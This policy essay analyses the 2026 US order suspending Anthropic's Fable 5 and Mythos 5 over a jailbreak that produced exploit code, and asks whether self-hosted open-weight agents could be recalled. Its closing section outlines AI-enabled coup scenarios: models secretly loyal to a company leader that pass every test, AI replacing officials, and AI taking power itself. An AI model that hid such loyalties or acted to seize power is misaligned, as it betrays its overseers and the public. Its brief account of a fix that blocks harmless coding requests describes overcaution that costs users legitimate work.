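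Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 pm. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That included foreign nationals in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

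The letter did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic disabled both for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

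Anthropic's records listed accounts but not users' citizenship, so the company could withdraw Fable from everyone in an evening but not from foreigners alone. Earlier rulers usually had the opposite problem. Hideyoshi's officials could tell a farmer from a warrior, but they did not know what weapons the farmer had at home.

### What the jailbreak could do

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same flaws. All eight models tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

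Anthropic had a stake in this result, but several outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so her review was not fully independent. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). SC World's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes their argument that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws.

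Officials saw much more danger. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not worry the government in the same way because none had reached the level of Mythos. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), officials wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The report did not give grounds for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

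In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, elsewhere in the department. Anthropic writes that researchers from this centre tested Fable's original safeguards and their later replacements and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which is awkward for Kessler if accurate.

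Anthropic's retests do not fully resolve the government's concern. They show that the Amazon researchers could have got the same help from a cheaper model, but not what a more determined attacker might have extracted from Fable by similar means. Anthropic describes the underlying model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other. Officials could not settle this on a Friday afternoon. Their uncertainty was a fair reason to switch the model off for a few days while somebody checked, but a weaker reason to keep it off for more than two weeks.

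Officials may also have demanded something impossible. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, and many security experts believe no developer knows how to build these. Applying that demand to every company would have stopped most new releases.

### Why the government used export law

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. He specified that this part of the order did not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The order gave the government no power to block Fable, and the voluntary framework did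 not exist yet. But agencies kept their existing legal powers, including one that the Commerce Department could use the same afternoon.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department can require companies to get a licence before exporting certain goods, software and technology. It can impose this requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Kessler told the committee that the letters did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

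Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second allows the government to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Under a further rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so the controls could apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco.

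The legal difficulty was that Anthropic had not sent the model to anyone. Users received answers, while the weights stayed on the provider's computers. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. House members evidently thought the department did not already have this power.

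The department could reply that answers are enough to copy a model. A foreign laboratory can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the rule on deemed exports. If that laborious copying doesn't count as a release of technology, there seems to be little reason to count distillation as one.

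The second provision was also a strange basis for a worldwide ban, because it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries, while the letter applied equally to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. Rozenshtein still thought the government's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, partly because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

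Hosting made the models easy to recall but also weakened the legal case for recalling them, because the users had never possessed anything that Anthropic could have exported. Anthropic still obeyed within hours, long before a court could have decided whether it had to. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, eleven days after losing access.

Members of Congress from both parties wanted to know what standard the department had applied. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four of them asked whether other models had the same capability, whether officials had tested them all in the same way, and who would decide when Fable could return. They also asked whether the department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 Act requires before the department controls an emerging technology.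 The questions were reasonable, since even the Highland Act of 1746 let owners read what the offence was.

### Who still had Mythos

Some organisations kept an older version of Mythos throughout. The security company Dragos and the network company Cisco confirmed that they still had Mythos Preview, the April model, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* explains that Anthropic understood the order to cover Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so it probably did not affect earlier versions. There is no good evidence that any customer kept either of the two withdrawn models for the whole period.

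Americans apparently had an advantage even in access to the preview. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing, but the agency later learned that it would not get access. The Next Web infers that Anthropic was deciding case by case who kept the preview, though it was unclear how it made those decisions.

The NSA seems to have lost Mythos 5 as well, at least in part. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites two unnamed people, one of whom thought the agency might still have earlier versions. Some analysts heard on a Friday that they would lose access. If that was a week after the order, the agency kept Mythos 5 longer than other users did. The NSA, which had reportedly asked for the controls, was using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in the government's own networks.

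### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides talked for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable stayed off. Mythos had far fewer users than Fable, and Anthropic already knew who they were, so the nationality problem was much easier to manage.

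The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable generally available again on 1 July, more than eighteen days after switching it off. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

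Fable also came back with a new classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and that blocked requests go to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris's prediction that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders seems to have been at least partly right.

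Anthropic made some broader commitments too. For models that push forward capabilities relevant to national security, it would give the government earlier access to both the model and its safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four parts:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools
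- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to do to use it
- how easily other people can find it

On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first of these. The company designed the scale after losing an argument about this, so the favourable result is unsurprising. But if officials had agreed on a scale like it beforehand, the two sides could have argued on 12 June about something more specific than whether Anthropic was being serious enough.

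Other developers noticed what had happened. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Altman wrote that the process wasn't optimal. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary framework. When officials enforce the framework this way, companies have about as little choice in following it as Hideyoshi's lords had in collecting their farmers' swords.

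### A recall without house searches

A ruler who wants to take weapons away faces five tasks, and the government found the first two, locating the holders and collecting the weapons, almost effortless. It had to find only Anthropic, rather than hundreds of millions of users. Collecting the models took one letter and an evening, and neither officials nor Anthropic's staff needed to speak to any user. Peisistratus had needed a trick to get the Athenians' arms into one place, but Fable's users had never had their own copies of the model.

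The inequality for an owner's choice therefore applied to Anthropic rather than to its users, who had no decision to make. Anthropic faced a heavy penalty, *F*, and the chance of discovery, *p*, was close to 1, because any official could open an account and see whether Fable answered. Keeping the model on was worth a great deal to the company, but less than avoiding criminal prosecution.

Checking was easy for the same reason, but only because Anthropic had switched Fable off for everyone. If it had blocked only foreigners, an American official could not have learned by logging in whether a user in Shanghai still had access. Some customers also used the models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for business clients, advised them to check their software for anything that might still send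 requests to either model. Those requests would fail because the models were off at the source.

The government did much worse at preventing replacement. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and the government could not switch off copies of Kimi that people were already running themselves. Users could get the particular help that had alarmed Amazon elsewhere that same night. The recall did remove something, because attackers could not get the full ability of Mythos elsewhere. How much it removed depends on whether the jailbreak would ever have reached that ability, which the two sides disputed.

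Withdrawing Fable did not reduce the need for it either, because companies still had flaws to find. They complained, as the loyal clans had in the Highlands, that the order bound law-abiding people while attackers used whatever they liked. The comparison is not exact, because attackers lost Fable too. Officials did hope to use the time to strengthen the government's own systems, which would have made an attacker's model less dangerous.

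The recall was also a fairly mild test of what users will tolerate. Users had had Fable for only three days, so few had probably come to depend on it, and they could return to the models they had used the week before. An owner whose agent ran on Fable lost the newest model but kept the agent and its files and accounts. Within days, both Anthropic and the government said they wanted Fable back on sale. The government said it aimed to stop foreign intelligence services and hackers from misusing Fable, and ordinary Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell who they were.

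GPT-4o's users are probably a better guide to how people would react to losing an agent they had relied on for years. They had used the model for more than a year and had other models to switch to, yet they made OpenAI reverse its decision in about a day. OpenAI was free to restore the model, though. In June 2026 Anthropic wanted to restore Fable to its users but could not do so for eighteen days.

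## AI agents that run on their owners' machines

Anthropic could take Fable away from everyone in an evening because its users never had a copy of the model. No company can switch off a copy of an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer.

### The parts of an agent

An agent consists of a model, agent software, hardware, and accounts and tools. The model decides what to do. The agent software passes it the owner's request and carries out its decisions. Both run on hardware, which may be the owner's laptop or a rented server. The agent acts through its accounts and tools, such as an email login, a web browser or a folder of files.

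Suppose an owner asks an agent to move a dental appointment. The software sends the request to the model, along with a list of tools it can use. The model returns an instruction to search the owner's email for the dentist's last message. The software runs the search and sends back the result, and the model then outputs an instruction to open the dentist's booking page. This repeats until the appointment has been moved. A competent programmer could write a basic version of this loop in a day, so nearly all of the agent's ability comes from the model.

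An owner can keep a private copy of a model if its developer has published the weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight releases from open-source ones, which also include the training data and code. An owner with only the weights can run and modify a model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Owners can also keep copies of the agent software. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, is open source, so anyone can copy its code.

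A saved password for an account works only while the bank or email company accepts it, no matter how well the owner has hidden the rest of the agent.

Many people combine private and hosted parts, for example by running OpenClaw at home but connecting it to a hosted model. After a recall of hosted models, an agent can keep working without a replacement model only if its current model is on hardware the owner controls.

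### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its parameters (another word for its weights) in memory. The amount is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

because there are eight bits in a byte. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but users can round it to 4 bits and lose only a little accuracy. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 gigabytes (GB). The text the agent is working on takes up a few more, so the model fits on a good laptop with 24 or 32 GB of memory.

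A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. No ordinary laptop has that much, but a server with eight 80 GB AI chips does. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger still, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
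| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

Storing a model is much easier than running it. The trillion-parameter model fits on an ordinary external drive, and its owner can keep it in a drawer until a suitable machine is available, though it isn't much use in the meantime.

### How good the downloadable models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and hosted models in days. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available proprietary model that had scored at least as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

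On 3 December 2026 the best hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a hosted model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the hosted models. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so it needs about 550 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

Ergo matched the index score of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model that Anthropic had switched off in June on the government's orders. Less than six months later, anyone with a large enough server could download a model with the same score, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed that score in November. The index measures general ability, so an equal score doesn't prove that Ergo is as good as Fable at finding software flaws. But a government that recalls hosted models to keep an ability out of private hands evidently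 has only months before open-weight models catch up.

Other estimates of the gap range from four to ten months. The research group Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on how long a task a model can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to what users would notice.

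These comparisons also overstate what an agent on a typical laptop can do, because the leading open-weight models are far too big to run on one. An owner with 32 GB of memory has to use a smaller model, which will usually be weaker. That may not matter much for simple tasks like moving a dental appointment. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models did better on longer ones.

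### What governments restricted in 2026

The clearest official action against agents on private machines came from China. In March 2026 government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Several told employees to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Some notices also covered personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

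The notices were internal, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed people. One of these people said the ban extended to the families of military personnel, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026). Other notices only required staff to get approval first. China's cybersecurity response centre gave similar advice publicly, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.

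The Chinese authorities did not try to take OpenClaw from the public. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), a vulnerability database under the industry ministry published "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw users, which included installing official updates, limiting the agent's exposure to the internet and giving it only the permissions it needed. *China's OpenClaw craze*, from the Shanghai university SUFE, reports that OpenClaw has 20 million monthly users and that cloud companies are competing to offer one-click installation.

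The US government also restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek's models at work, though Americans could still run them at home. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them. The order, published in October, also covers other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. Officials feared that users' data could reach Beijing and that the models might hide malware, according to Stan (2026) in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*.

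Both governments acted as employers. An employer owns the office computers, can inspect them without a warrant and can sack anyone who disobeys, so *p*, the chance of discovery, is high and *F*, the penalty, is easy to impose. Employees could still use the same software at home, much as Edo's townspeople could keep their swords indoors. These orders are therefore poor evidence of what would happen if a government tried to remove agents from homes.

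### Cutting off the supply of weights

Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are places that many users have to go through. The most obvious chokepoint is a hosting site such as Hugging Face, where people download open models.

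Officials have discussed restricting Americans' access to Chinese models but have not banned it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the Trump administration considered several ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on an Axios report, lists cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases among them. It also says that in 2025 the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using the laboratories' technology without a licence.

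The idea of a ban seems to have faded by late summer. Mozilla wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that in August the White House was planning to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI.

Two objections probably counted against a ban on Chinese AI models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, thought it would be nearly impossible to enforce because people could download the weights. Cybersecurity defenders also had uses for the models. An essay in Lawfare opposing an outright ban quotes a company that used an open-weight model on its own computers to investigate an attack. The investigation took hours instead of the usual days, and the company didn't have to send sensitive data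 to anyone else.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that enforcement would be easier than this suggests. It compares the objection to the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns", and argues that governments have banned guns anyway and made the public safer. It also argues that people would have to get dangerous model weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could reach all of these companies.

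This is a good argument about Kimi K3, which needs 1,400 GB of memory, but a much weaker one about a 13.5 GB model. Removing a model from a hosting site doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, which they can share directly or through file-sharing networks. When Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, somebody put it on one of these networks within about a week. A hosting ban would mostly stop casual users who hadn't downloaded the model before the ban.

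### Blocking software and accounts

A government could order Apple and Google to remove agent software from their app stores. Several governments have had other apps removed, but none appears to have done this to self-hosted agents. Such an order would work best on phones that accept programs only from the official store. On a laptop, the owner can install OpenClaw from a copy of its code, and even if every copy disappeared, a programmer could write a replacement.

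The ban might still make agents more dangerous to their owners. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* describes malicious installers that criminals disguised as OpenClaw. If people could not get the program from an official source, more of them would presumably install one of these by mistake.

Banks, email companies and shops could instead refuse to deal with agents, though a government order requiring this is hypothetical too. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that regulators were asking banks about AI agents and Chinese-built models in October 2026. Asking a bank about its risks is a much milder step than ordering it to lock out its customers' software.

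The public may be more sympathetic to this measure than to a search of their laptops. Lawfare describes the alarm in China over a phone with a built-in agent called Doubao. One user found that the agent could show a bank balance on other devices where the user had logged in. People who worry about this might be glad if their bank kept agents out.

An agent can evade the block by using its owner's browser and password, so that its activity looks like the customer's. The bank could require a face scan or a code from the owner's phone before each payment. An owner who wants the payment will complete the check, but having to be present makes the agent much less useful. The check would also annoy customers who have no agent, and might lock out disabled people who use software to operate their computers.

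This is closer to a ban on use than a ban on possession. Nobody needs to find the copies, because an agent without accounts is worth less to its owner, and *V* falls for everyone at once. But the agent could still write programs, work on files and search public websites. Losing the agent's access to a bank account would matter little to someone who wanted it to break into other people's computers.

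### Controls on computers and chips

Few people own a server with 500 GB of memory for AI, so most private users of the largest models have to rent one. A government could require cloud companies to identify their customers and check what they run. The nearest American precedent is a set of reporting requirements for leading AI developers and cloud providers, which the Commerce Department set out in September 2024, according to CEPA. They applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far more than one personal agent would perform in a thousand years. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the requirements in January 2025.

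Checks on people running existing models are therefore hypothetical. A cloud company could look for files that match known model weights, but changing a single number gives a file a different digital fingerprint. It could inspect customers' work more closely, though businesses pay for cloud computing partly on the understanding that the provider won't. A customer could also avoid these checks by renting a server abroad or running a smaller model at home.

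Controls built into the chips themselves would reach further. One version has a chip report its location, which helps officials find chips smuggled into a banned country. In early December 2026, a headline on the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was adding chip-location software. The same page cites a New York Times report that nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips had reached firms in China, so sellers and smugglers can get round the existing controls.

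A government could use location software to learn that a chip was in Ohio, but not whether it was running a forbidden agent. To stop the agent, the chip would have to be designed not to run models without a licence. Such a chip is hypothetical, and it would be difficult to make because a chip multiplies numbers, and the numbers in a banned model look much like those in a permitted one. Owners might alter the software that controls the chip, and they could keep using older chips. The lord of Kaga could limit shooting by rationing gunpowder because every shot used some up, but a laptop sold in 2026 will keep running its model for years.

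### Banning possession

A government could make it a crime to keep the weights, but none seems to have proposed this for ordinary users of general-purpose models. In November 2026, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anybody could implement it. Governments do ban possession of some other files, most obviously images of child abuse.

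The police would first have to find the owners. There is no equivalent of the Tokugawa gun registers. Hosting sites may have records of some downloads, but these would not show whether the person still had the model or had given it to friends.

Owners could also delete a model in front of a police officer and still have another copy on a memory stick, whereas a Highlander who handed in his only musket no longer had one. Officials could therefore infer even less about the remaining copies from a count of deletions than they could about the remaining weapons from a heap of broken muskets. To find the other copies, they would have to examine every device in the house, including encrypted ones, and they would still miss a drive buried in the garden or an online account in somebody else's name.

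The police could search a few houses and severely punish anyone who had kept a copy of an agent, hoping to deter everyone else. This might work on most people, since an ordinary user is unlikely to risk prison for help with email. Those who still kept their copies would tend to be the people with the most use for them or the best hiding places.

### Recall and withdrawal in the EU

The European Union's AI Act already covers recalling AI systems, and its *Article 3* distinguishes recall from withdrawal. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market. Recall is any measure that aims to get a system back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. Removing an agent from a shop would be a withdrawal, and disabling agents that businesses had already installed would be a recall.

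The definition of recall fits personal AI agents poorly. The Act counts people and organisations as deployers when they control their use of an AI system, but it excludes private use unrelated to their work. An accountant is a deployer when running an agent for clients, but not when using the same agent to plan a holiday. Read literally, the definition does not cover agents that people use only privately.

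*Article 93* of the Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter.

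Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power to "request" as a power to require action, with recall as the most extreme case. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, including later dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission's current text of Article 93 has no amendment marked, and the amended version at artificialintelligenceact.eu keeps the same definitions of recall and withdrawal.

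Article 93 would work well against a hosted model, because the provider could switch it off for European users. The provider of an open-weight model could take down its own download page and ask people to delete their copies, but it could not make them delete them. These steps might still count as a recall, because the definition covers measures "aiming to achieve" the result. Requests under Article 93 go to the provider, not to the person with the copy, so the article gives officials no power to search anyone's laptop.

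### When 95 per cent comply

If ten million people in a country ran the same 27-billion-parameter model and the government ordered them all to delete it, 95% compliance would be a remarkable success by the standards of the campaigns in Scotland and Japan, but it would still leave 500,000 copies.

If these were muskets, 9.5 million of the 10 million people would be unarmed. The gunsmiths of Sakai made 3,883 guns in 1653, and at that rate they would have needed more than 2,400 years to rearm them.

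A model's owner can make another copy for almost nothing. Sending 13.5 GB over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 18 minutes. If everyone who has the model gave it to one new person each week, the 500,000 copies would double weekly and reach 16 million after five weeks. All ten million people could have the model back by then.

The government might try to prevent this by searching harder. If 99.9% of users complied, only 10,000 copies would remain, a fiftieth as many. At the same rate of sharing, these would become 10.24 million after ten weeks. The extra searches would have delayed the spread by about five weeks.

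Real people would not share so regularly. Many of the 9.5 million would be afraid to accept a copy, and some holders would be afraid to offer one. But a few bold people with a file-sharing site could distribute as many copies as hundreds of thousands of cautious ones. The number of copies left therefore matters much less than whether people still want the model and dare to get it. That depends on *V*, *p* and *F*, which a government can try to change without finding any copies.

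Time would help the government more. Wade hoped that hidden Highland arms would rust. A model's file doesn't decay, but the model falls behind as newer ones are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best hosted models when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the file hadn't changed. If its owners got nothing newer, they would be 458 days behind a year after that.

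The agent would also get worse at some jobs, because the websites it used would change and it would get no further training, though it could still look up recent facts. Its software would become less safe as people found flaws in it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used published security fixes that had not yet reached users to work out attacks on six releases of Firefox. An owner who could not safely get updates for a forbidden agent would be open to such attacks for much longer.

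Owners could repair the agent software and retrain the model a little, but they could hardly build its successor. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included everything needed to reproduce the training data. New models of this quality come from a few laboratories with a lot of computing power, and those laboratories are much easier to find than 500,000 laptops.

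If a government stopped laboratories from publishing new weights, existing copies would remain but become outdated. Other governments would have to do the same, because users could replace their old copies with a single new release from a foreign laboratory. The Lawfare essay against a ban mentions reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models. If China adopted them, American users would lose their main source of the best open-weight models even without a ban from Washington.

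How much an agent's ageing matters depends on what it is for. An agent that negotiates prices against other people's agents loses value when theirs improve, as a gun kept for protection does when the neighbours get better guns. An agent that sorts email will be about as useful in 2030 as it is now, and so will one that breaks into old computers, provided their owners have not updated them.

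## Who could order a recall, and what could stop it

Hidden copies of an AI model fall behind newer models, and the newest models run in data centres owned by a few companies. A government could therefore leave people's laptops alone, order those companies to cut off the public, and keep using the models itself. Machiavelli advised princes to disarm new subjects except for the princes' own supporters, and such a recall would do much the same. Users couldn't tell from the order alone whether officials were removing a dangerous product or keeping a useful one for themselves.

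### Ruling without much help

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. Hideyoshi relied on his lords to collect swords, and Wade had trouble finding even one justice of the peace in the Highlands. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would need soldiers, police officers and civil servants to go along with it, and would fail if enough of them refused.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make most of this cooperation unnecessary. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI company could build models that are secretly loyal to that leader, pass every test and later act on that loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is better than any human at hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design. Davidson, who works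 at the research institute Forethought, also discusses the argument in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025).

Exclusive access matters because such abilities are most useful against people who lack them. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in the software of banks, ministries and power stations. If everyone has the model, their staff can find the same flaws and fix most of them. If only the president's office has it, the flaws stay unfixed and the president can exploit them at any time.

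A group can get exclusive access to a system by developing it and not sharing it, or by recalling it after the public has it. A company could recall a model without any order, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for commercial reasons, but if it wanted the model to itself, it would find it easier never to release it.

Somebody still has to arrest people and guard buildings, and most soldiers are human. Davidson and his co-authors are writing about more capable systems than today's, including military robots. But AI could help a plot well before it replaced every soldier, by reducing the number of people who have to keep quiet. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If it needs only 50, the chance is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

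Rivals would also catch up with a group that had exclusive access to the best AI, perhaps soon, since the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only about three months. But three months could be enough if the group used its AI to develop better AI and its lead kept growing. A government with data centres could also run a great many copies of a model while a citizen's laptop ran one.

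A plotter would have to trust the AI as well. Someone who replaces an army with machines has few people left to keep the machines in check, and the machines might refuse an illegal order or take power for themselves. This risk should deter careful plotters, though perhaps not reckless ones. But whoever controls a model's training can try to train it not to refuse.

The argument gives a good reason to fear exclusive access, but a weaker reason to want everyone to own an agent. The paper recommends that AI companies share their strongest systems with several bodies that can check one another, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A parliament or a court with a strong model could examine the government's actions. A citizen's agent could also help by reading budgets and court judgments, but it would be of little use against an army.

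### A selective recall, step by step

A government that wanted to keep the strongest agents for itself would probably begin by giving a safety reason, and a real one is usually available. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it restricted Anthropic's models, and Anthropic complained that the department's letter gave no details.

Officials would then send orders to a few providers. The June order is a precedent, but for only one provider. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's leading models, although they had shown comparable abilities. No government appears to have ordered all the leading providers to withdraw their models at once, but each additional order would be no harder to write than the first.

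The next step would be to exempt approved bodies, as Hideyoshi had let warriors keep their swords. In a close precedent, more than 100 named companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 while the public was still waiting for Fable. The Irish Times reported that American officials and company executives said just after the order that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models. They may have meant the April preview of Mythos, since some analysts at the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5.

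The last step would be permanent licensing, which has no American precedent for AI models. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But a licence to release a model is different from a permanent list of the people who may use it. Such a list would concentrate power the most, but for now it is conjecture. The closest historical case is the Indian Arms Act of 1878, which set up permanent licensing and exempted Europeans.

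There is no good evidence that the officials behind the June order had any such plan. Within days of the order, an official said that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute, an offer that someone trying to hoard the model would have been unlikely to make. Fable came back to the public after eighteen days.

The evidence for a pettier motive is a little better. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had fallen out with Anthropic over how the military could use its models, and wrote that every day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. The administration denied any connection with the earlier disputes. Even if it was acting on a grudge against one company, that wouldn't show that it planned to disarm the public. A later government with worse intentions could still copy the procedure.

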